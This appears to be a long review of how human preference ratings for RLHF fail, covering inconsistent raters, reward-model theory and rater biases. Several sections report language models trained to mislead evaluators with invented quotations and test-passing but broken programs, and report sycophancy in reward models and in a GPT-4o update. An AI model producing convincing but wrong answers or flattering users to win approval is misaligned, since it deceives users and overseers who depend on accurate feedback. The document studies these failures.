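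*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that both happen when people rate AI responses. Its first evidence comes from PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number.

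Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same response to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases. The shifts ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. They then sorted the cases by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A normal reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
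| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Misreading or confusion | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers selected because the scores were inconsistent. It doesn't measure how common non-attitudes, or ratings with no opinion behind them, are in general, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't work that out. They also sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, which this method made very likely.

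The greetings and some factual answers show that instability is not confined to difficult or open-ended tasks. One person scored the same accurate reply, about whether you can bury a geocache, at 89 points on one occasion and 15 on another. People may put the slider almost anywhere when there is little to judge.

But some of the 44 cases may not be changes of mind. After the first exchange in a PRISM conversation, people rated two responses from the same model side by side. A model can write the same short reply twice, so some "repeats" could be identical replies rated on the same screen. Ratings may also depend on the other responses shown. A plain greeting looks better next to a broken reply than next to a friendlier greeting.

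### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues also used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which American raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that, in their view, made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same rater gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. The overall figure hides large differences between the pairs:

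| Request | Average scores | Over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts about Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the most extreme case, a rater gave one version of the reactor pair 100 and the other 0. The average rating also fell by 15 points, so raters as a group saw a difference. One version mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output and could sound more like engineering. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and that judgement is debatable for this pair.

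The app pair is better evidence of unstable opinions than the Goldman Sachs questions, which nearly everyone thought harmless, leaving little room for scores to vary. The average scores for the app pair were almost the same, but more than one in five raters changed their scores by over 30 points, some up and some down.

### How often raters repeat their choices

To estimate how common unstable opinions are, researchers need repeated judgments that they didn't select for being inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small set. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, where one response drew on personal details about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

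When people compared the same answers to their own questions a second time, they preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though there were so few repeats that the gap could be chance. Because the questions were their own, not knowing what the user wanted can't explain the changes.

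The result also matters for agreement between different people. Suppose each rater has a settled preference and reports it correctly 80% of the time. The chance that a rater gives the same answer twice is then 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and two people with identical tastes would also agree 68% of the time. Many studies of chatbot answers find similar agreement, so unstable choices alone could produce these rates. This doesn't show that they do, because those studies used different raters and responses, and the 68% result counts a switch to "about the same" as a failure to repeat. But an agreement rate of 65% or 70% is not enough to show that people's tastes differ.

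Raters can also change their answers when the form of the question changes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students rate responses from Anthropic's dataset on a scale of 1 to 5 and, at another time, compare the same responses in pairs. A student's verdicts (A, B or no preference) under the two methods matched 60% of the time, hardly more often than those of two different students making the paired comparisons (59%). Kappa was somewhat higher for the same student, at 0.50 against 0.40. Only 12% of the verdicts were reversals. The other mismatches involved a choice in one format and no preference in the other.

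The pairs that students disagreed on most in one format were seldom the ones they disagreed on most in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on how researchers ask than on the responses. They may be right, but each item had only two raters, so a second run in the same format might also have picked out mostly different pairs.

Raters seem more consistent when the question is narrow. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, and later rescored some pairs with the responses in reverse order. They repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeating an exact score is harder than preferring the same response twice, so these results show more consistency than the 68% for preferences, though 24 cases is a very small sample.

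People can even defend a choice they didn't make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 crowdworkers to choose between chatbot responses and explain each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. The workers noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One person had picked an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, but then praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

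Wu sees this as evidence that raters construct their preferences. But the swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have chosen differently a second time. They may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, and some of their explanations still fitted the original choice. The result is a better reason to distrust the written explanations and later interviews that researchers often use to find out why raters disagree.

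### How raters read

Carelessness is the simplest explanation for unstable choices, and tracking how raters read can partly test it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference comparisons so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse, and recorded which words they uncovered and for how long. Three people judged each pair, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25. If the two choices were equally common, that would correspond to raw agreement of about 63%.

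Careless reading does not seem to have caused most of the disagreement. Raters who disagreed read a little more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and uncovered about the same share of the words. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, while raters who agreed were more likely to return to something they had already read.

This suggests that many disagreements come from close decisions and hesitation. The differences are small, though, and they don't show that reading slowly causes disagreement, since a difficult pair could cause both. Uncovering text with a mouse is also an unusual way to read. Raters often skipped the ends of responses, especially the ones they rejected, so they may have decided without seeing an important point there.

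### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and close decisions | The same rater changes sides | More raters |
| Unclear prompt | Raters assume different things about the request | A clearer prompt or more context |
| Unclear question | Each rater is consistent but reads the criterion differently | Better questions |
| No real opinion | Scores vary widely where there is little to judge | A "no preference" option |
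| Different tastes or values | Each rater is consistent and they still disagree | Keep the views apart |

More raters help when people share a view but report it unreliably. If each rater gives the shared view 80% of the time, a majority of five will give it 94% of the time. If instead 80% of people truly prefer A and 20% prefer B, a majority of five will also pick A 94% of the time, but the result will hide the people who prefer B. Asking the same people again can distinguish the two cases, because people with settled tastes should repeat their answers.

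Clearer prompts should help raters agree when they are guessing what the user meant. Doctors judging HealthBench replies disagreed about twice as often when the prompt was ambiguous or left out information. But real users write unclear prompts, and a developer who removes them all will learn nothing about how to answer them. It may be better to keep these prompts and tell raters what counts as a good response, such as whether the model should ask for clarification.

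Asking raters the same question twice won't reveal that it is unclear, because raters could each have their own interpretation and answer consistently both times. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Researchers have to ask raters how they understood the word, or replace it with separate questions about each meaning.

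Forcing raters to choose when they have no opinion adds noise to the training data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding such answers or giving them less weight. Removing inconsistent raters is riskier. In PluriHarms, raters classed as less consistent gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. PluriHarms measured consistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's scores. Someone who carefully separated mild prompts from severe ones could therefore count as inconsistent. Removing the less consistent raters would make the verdicts stricter, but not necessarily more accurate.

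When raters hold stable but different views, as the psychiatrists with different clinical outlooks may have had, developers can record each view separately or train a model to predict it. *PluriHarms* found that models adapted to individual raters predicted harm scores better than models of the consensus. This is evidence of lasting differences between people, because knowing the rater's identity wouldn't help if disagreement were pure noise. Some of the gain could come from rating habits, such as always using the top of the scale. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the most popular model in their American sample would be a person's first choice out of four only 45% of the time. Without repeated ratings, it's unclear how many people would choose the same favourite again.

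Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which gives a useful average across many raters but a poor estimate for any one of them. With 20 repeats, a rater who would make the same choice 68% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50%, the rate expected from coin tosses, to 85%.

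## When raters agree and are wrong

Repeating a question shows whether a rater is consistent, but a consistent rater can still be wrong. To measure accuracy, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer but don't give it to the raters. In one such experiment, people accepted about 70% of a model's wrong answers. In another, they missed most of the factual errors in confidently worded text. Raters also tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel can agree closely and still be wrong.

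### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches models to be right or only to seem right. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and had people judge each model's outputs from before and after training.

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Each rater saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed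 all the benchmark's tests (34 on average).

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

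| Task and source of reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' overall error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the result, reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the Chatbot Arena version. The 58.5% error rate is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

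The raters put in no less effort after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

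The programming raters' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63, but with correctness at only 0.49. If the raters had made independent mistakes, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at only 0.49², or 0.24. Much of their agreement must have come from something other than correctness, probably from running similar simple tests.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the experiment and found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages to about 480 tokens before the model saw them. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened versions no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models never saw the passages, so they had no way to recognise a right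 answer. In the rerun, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training on the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

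Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They said that cutting long inputs is common outside the largest companies, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long source. That may fairly describe some training, but the original paper presented its method as standard practice and didn't mention either choice.

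The question-answering results therefore don't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The programming result is less in doubt. The software truncated about 30% of the problems, but the critics doubted that this explained most of the effect. The critics also didn't repeat the human study, and its findings don't depend on why the model wrote as it did. Raters could read the passage and still accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were more polished.

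*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, but four kinds of misleading language became more common. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. This fits the idea that training can raise approval while lowering honesty, but the study doesn't test whether people accept more false answers.

### Confident wording

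In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) changed the tone of responses directly. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked which responses contained factual errors, and the researchers then checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused the request.

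| Hidden instruction | Errors marked by crowdworkers | Errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Confident responses were about twice as likely as cautious ones to contain a factual error, but crowdworkers marked errors in less than a third as many of them. The workers were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably spent under three minutes on a typical pair of responses, since the pay of 60 pence per pair came to more than £13 an hour.

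The percentages seem to come from only 50 to 60 responses per row, so the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% could be due to chance. The researchers were also checking examples for their own hypothesis. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to explain that way.

In an earlier part of the study, which used similar texts, crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1. This coefficient corrects for chance agreement and can stay high when one label dominates. Hosking and colleagues call 0.64 good agreement. But crowdworkers who all overlook an error also agree about it, so they can agree well and still miss most of the errors.

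Confident tone also correlated with higher overall ratings (0.68). This doesn't show that tone caused the ratings, because better responses may also sound more confident. The researchers also showed raters some responses written for a different prompt. Raters marked more factual errors in these, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. As with the psychiatrists' scores, a general impression seems to have affected a judgment that should have been separate.

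Later work confirms that human error checks are unreliable. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier raters had labelled factually consistent with their sources and, using suggestions from a language model, found errors in 128 of them. People also mark errors that aren't there. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 crowdworker annotations and judged only 45.3% correct, even though the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task. Neither study varied the tone of the text, so neither tests whether a confident tone affects how well people find errors.

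### Agreeing with the user

A response can also win approval by telling people what they already believe, which AI researchers call sycophancy. To find its origin, Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 preference comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors that a response would be preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

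The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception, and five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that explained the mistake and one that agreed with it. To make the agreeable response persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

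The reward model used to train Claude 2 erred more often. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable response higher than the full explanation 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeable response higher in 95% of all cases. The crowdworkers' errors are evidence that people can be persuaded of something false. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, and a real user who does might be even easier to persuade.

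Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, revisited the question using three datasets, including Anthropic's. They separated cases where the user was right from cases where agreeing would be a mistake. An LLM judge scored how agreeable each response was. The researchers then calculated how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the other response, minus how often it was less agreeable.

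| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement. Much of the preference was for agreement with people who were right. In Anthropic's data, the gap was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones.

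Unlike the other datasets, Chatbot Arena has its largest gap in the table for moral claims that deserved correction. Its voters are users judging replies to their own messages, while Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. People may be less willing to reward a correction when they are the ones being corrected, though the datasets also differ in their prompts and models. The LLM judge's labels matched the human majority about 92% of the time, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence.

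### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

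Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable responses. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

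Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the automated evaluations generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. It had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. If users like being agreed with, sycophancy will look like an improvement in a trial that measures whether they like the model.

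OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and changes to the model's memory may also have contributed. The company hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The episode is therefore better evidence that user approval can fail to reveal a problem than that user ratings caused this one.

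### Length and formatting in public votes

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. In 2024 its operators tried to separate style from substance, partly to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the adjustment. In simplified form, it adds a term for style:

P(A beats B) = logistic(rA − rB + b × (style of A − style of B))

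Here style is a measurable property such as length, and b is its estimated effect on votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever models wrote them, that advantage is included in b instead of the models' scores. Controlling for length and markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) changed the ranking. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's public ranking also controls for loading time, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

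*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applied a similar analysis to about 137,000 votes on 116 models from compar:IA, a French government-backed site. Bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable associations with winning. Many of the other associations overlapped, which is expected because long answers also tend to have more headings and lists.

These studies can't establish that voters are making mistakes. A longer answer may be more complete, and headings can make it easier to use. Arena similarly warns that cheerful answers may also be better ones. But *compar:IA* (2026), the French site's own account, acknowledges that some users may vote based on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. To find out how much of the effect is bias, researchers would need to vary the formatting of the same text without changing its content.

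The experts' high agreement on LLMBar suggests that style doesn't always sway raters. The experts knew they were judging whether a response followed the instruction, whereas visitors to a voting site choose their own standard.

### Why shared bias does more harm than scattered error

Suppose the quality of responses has a variance of 4, and each rater adds an individual error with a variance of 6. The intraclass correlation for one rater is then 4/10, or 0.40. Now suppose all the raters also like confident prose, which adds a shared bias with a variance of 4, unrelated to quality. The intraclass correlation rises to 8/14, or 0.57, although the ratings are now a worse measure of quality.

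| | Individual error only | Shared bias added |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Reliability of ten raters' average | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| One rater's correlation with quality | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Ten raters' correlation with quality | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Correlation with quality for unlimited raters | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Because averaging doesn't remove the bias, adding raters can't raise the correlation with quality above 0.71 in this example. A researcher who saw only the reliability figures would prefer the biased panel.

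Majority votes have the same problem. In one of the question-answering settings, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after. If all the wrong answers were equally convincing and the raters judged independently, taking the majority vote of five raters would lower the first figure to 33% but raise the second to 76%. With 25 raters, the second would rise to 94%. Two raters would also agree about wrong answers slightly more often after training, 55% of the time instead of 52%.

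In RLHF, scattered errors mostly shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores. When raters share a bias toward some feature of a response, such as a confident tone or bold text, the reward model can learn to treat that feature as part of quality. Training then pushes the language model to produce more of it. If quality and bias vary equally, as in the example, bias accounts for about half the lead of a response with an unusually high average score.

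*From Lists to Emojis* found that biasing less than 1% of the data towards a format was enough to give a reward model a significant bias towards it. Random mistakes in 1% of comparisons would do much less harm, because they wouldn't all favour the same feature.

A bias shared within one group may not extend to another. Voters on Chatbot Arena tended to reward agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters didn't. OpenAI's testers noticed something that its user trial had not revealed. Recruiting raters with different roles and habits can therefore help more than adding raters of the same kind, provided developers investigate disagreements between groups instead of averaging them away. Tools for finding errors could reduce the biases that come from raters not checking.

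### Tasks without an answer key

All the accuracy figures depend on an answer that the researchers knew and the raters didn't. A short story or research report as a whole usually has no such answer. Wen and colleagues expect their findings to extend to more open-ended work because the same human weaknesses would affect it. This is a reasonable inference, but their experiment didn't test it.

The inference is most convincing for open-ended work that contains checkable facts. The product descriptions and summaries in Hosking and colleagues' study had no single right version, but they contained false statements that most crowdworkers missed. A research report has many more statements to check, and readers have less time for each one. The inference is weaker for matters of taste. If readers prefer a confident narrator in a short story, that may be part of what makes the story good, and nobody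 has a separate measure of quality to prove them wrong.

Researchers can partly get around this by planting errors. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), had crowdworkers, experts and LLM judges compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately improved the LLM judges' ratings, especially on factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers'. Planted errors can show whether raters notice a false date or an invented source. They are less useful for testing whether raters notice poor judgment in a long argument, because the researchers would first have to agree on what good judgment looks like.

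## What disagreement does to a reward model in theory

When raters make random mistakes, a reward model needs more labels (a label is one rater's choice between two responses), but with enough of them the mistakes cancel out and the model can learn the right order. When raters rank the responses differently because their tastes differ, more labels don't cancel out the disagreement, and the response with the highest score can depend on which other responses the developers included in the comparisons.

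### From agreement to accuracy

Recall that when each rater independently picks the better response in a pair with probability p, raw agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)²

The left side is kappa when the two choices are equally common. At 71% agreement, kappa is 0.42 and its square root is about 0.65, so p is (1 + 0.65) / 2, or 82%.

The same quantity determines how many labels a developer needs. If a vote for the better response counts as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1, perfect raters average 1 and raters with accuracy p average 2p − 1, so the signal in each label is multiplied by 2p − 1. Random error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so learning a pattern equally well takes about 1 / (2p − 1)² times as many labels as it would with perfect raters, which equals 1 / (2a − 1).

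| Raw agreement | Where researchers found it | Implied accuracy of a rater | Labels needed, relative to perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | following an instruction | 97% | 1.1 times |
| 71% | research reports | 82% | 2.4 times |
| 63% | open-ended conversations | 75% | 3.8 times |
| 55% | research reports, ties allowed | 66% | 10 times |

The amount of data needed rises steeply as agreement approaches 50%. At the 52% agreement of the students who compared short stories, disagreement would multiply it by 25. The bottom row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes two options and the experts in that row could also declare a tie.

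Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for labels that flip at random. If a share ε of labels flips, their method needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would with no flips. These flips are in addition to the randomness that the Bradley–Terry formula already includes for close pairs, so treating all disagreement as flips is a simplification.

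Under these assumptions, labeling new pairs is usually better than labeling the same pair again. At 71% agreement, a majority vote of three raters is right 92% of the time and carries about 0.70 of the information in a perfect label. Three single votes on different pairs carry 0.42 each, or 1.26 in total. Developers still need some repeated votes to measure how much their raters disagree.

The accuracies in the table also depend on the assumption that raters make mistakes independently. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) relaxes this assumption, requiring only that when one rater is right, the others are at least as likely as usual to be right. For a large panel, average accuracy is then at most the square root of raw agreement, or 84% when agreement is 71%. Accuracy can be far lower when raters share a bias.

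### Does human agreement limit a model's accuracy?

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the most a model can achieve. Lv and colleagues call their experts' 71.4% agreement on research reports a "practical upper bound" for models trained on those labels. Their best model matched the experts' majority vote on 65.7% of held-out pairs. They conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's own limits.

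Whether 71.4% is a limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If all pairs are equally hard, each rater picks the better report 82.7% of the time. Alternatively, 42.8% of pairs could be so clear that everyone agrees, while the other 57.2% are coin tosses. Both cases produce the same agreement:

| | All pairs equally hard | Clear pairs and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 71.4% | 71.4% |
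| All three raters agree | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Perfect model matches one rater | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| Perfect model matches the majority of three | 92.1% | 71.4% |

A perfect model here always picks the response most raters would prefer. When pairs are equally hard, it agrees with raters more often than they agree with one another, because it doesn't repeat their random mistakes. When raters choose at random, no one can predict the majority, so the model's maximum accuracy falls to the rate at which raters agree.

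If the raters vote independently on each pair, a perfect model's match with the majority of three lies between these two figures for any mixture of easy and hard pairs. A perfect model would therefore match the majority at least 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues' model could be 6 to 26 points short of what is achievable, and we can't tell how far short from their agreement rate.

The share of unanimous votes doesn't help either, because pairwise agreement determines it when there are three raters and two options. The identical figures in the table illustrate this.

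Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between raters limits how well a model can agree with them. Two simulated raters sorted items into two classes by applying the same rule with a lot of randomness. Kappa between the raters averaged 0.16, but kappa between them and a model trained on 1,000 of their labels averaged about 0.35. The model agreed with them more because it always gave the likelier answer, while each rater sometimes gave the less likely one. Its agreement with the raters could still fall below their agreement with each other when they used information that it lacked. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems, from six papers, that exceeded the agreement between people.

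### What five votes reveal

Five raters per pair are enough to tell the two cases apart. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers compared each pair of images from four AI models on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The vote counts show that two designers agreed about 57.6% of the time. The table compares the actual votes with those each case would produce at that rate.

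| Vote | Actual share | All pairs equally hard | Clear pairs and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 38.6% | 26.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 44.9% | 53.0% |

The actual votes are much closer to the pattern expected if every pair were equally difficult. In that case, a perfect model could match the five-designer majority 83% of the time, compared with 58% if the disagreement came only from coin tosses. The pairs surely vary somewhat in difficulty, so the real limit is probably a little below 83%.

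Zhu and colleagues propose lower ceilings on accuracy. One, 76.7%, assumes that a perfect model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 vote right and half of the 3–2 votes. But a perfect model could get more than half of the 3–2 votes right. If each designer has a 69% chance of choosing the better image, that image also wins 69% of the 3–2 votes. The researchers' warning that any accuracy above 78% is suspect may therefore be too strict.

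Their other limit, 74.1%, is meant to show how often one designer matches the majority of the other four, but their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority, which inflates the figure. Five people tossing coins would score 68.75% by the same formula. The small model they trained reached 61.1%, so it has room to improve under either limit.

Using the same votes to set a limit and to test a model against it creates another problem, because the limit then partly reflects chance features of those votes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's raters into two groups, one for estimating the limit and one for scoring the model. If a model beats the limit by more than the margin of error, the researchers treat this as a warning of leaked test labels, mismatched procedures or a limit that is too low,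 rather than as evidence of superhuman performance.

### When raters have different rankings

When 69% of raters prefer one response to another, the split can come from mistakes or from differences in taste. The cause doesn't matter for learning which response most people prefer in a single pair, but it does matter when a reward model has to put several responses on one scale.

Suppose raters make no mistakes, but 60% rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and 40% rank them B, C, A.

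| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats both of the others head to head, but B has the highest total under the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the usual reward model ranks responses by Borda count, which is their average win rate against the other responses. Training adjusts each score until the response's predicted average win rate matches the observed one. A higher score means a higher predicted chance of beating any given rival, so a response with a higher average win rate must get a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a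 model that can give each response any score.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the example gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. No set of scores can fit all three comparisons. If A is ahead of B and B is far ahead of C on a single scale, A must be even further ahead of C than B is, but 40% of raters prefer C to A.

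There is a case for B winning, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. But avoiding last places counted for more than winning head to head because of the fitting method, and the developers never decided that it should.

### How the choice of responses changes the winner

If the developers leave C out, A wins with 60% of the votes. If they include C and draw both responses in each comparison at random from a pool, the result depends on how common C is. B's win rate against C is 40 points higher than A's, but its win rate against A or B is 10 points lower (a response would win half the time against a copy of itself). B therefore gets the highest score only if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Adding C can change which of the two good responses gets the higher score, even though nobody ranks C first.

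Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found the same dependence in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The dependence remains even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, raising a third response's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Those two start nearly tied, so such a small change won't usually matter.

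They also show that DPO can favour a compromise. In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. If each user's satisfaction is expressed as a number, long and short summaries have a higher average than medium ones, but DPO favours medium.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a condition that prevents these reversals in a related method, identity preference optimization. The condition is that if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry formula always meet this condition. The example with A, B and C doesn't, because B beats C by 100% to 0% but A beats C by only 60% to 40%.

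Developers often train in rounds, with the current model writing the responses for the next set of comparisons, so the pool of responses changes as the model improves. In the example, a model that learns to avoid C may push C's share of the pool below a fifth, and the next round would then favour A instead of B. Chen and colleagues proved that training in rounds can keep oscillating when majority preferences form a cycle. Even when everyone's votes fit one ranking, training in rounds can make the model concentrate on a few responses.

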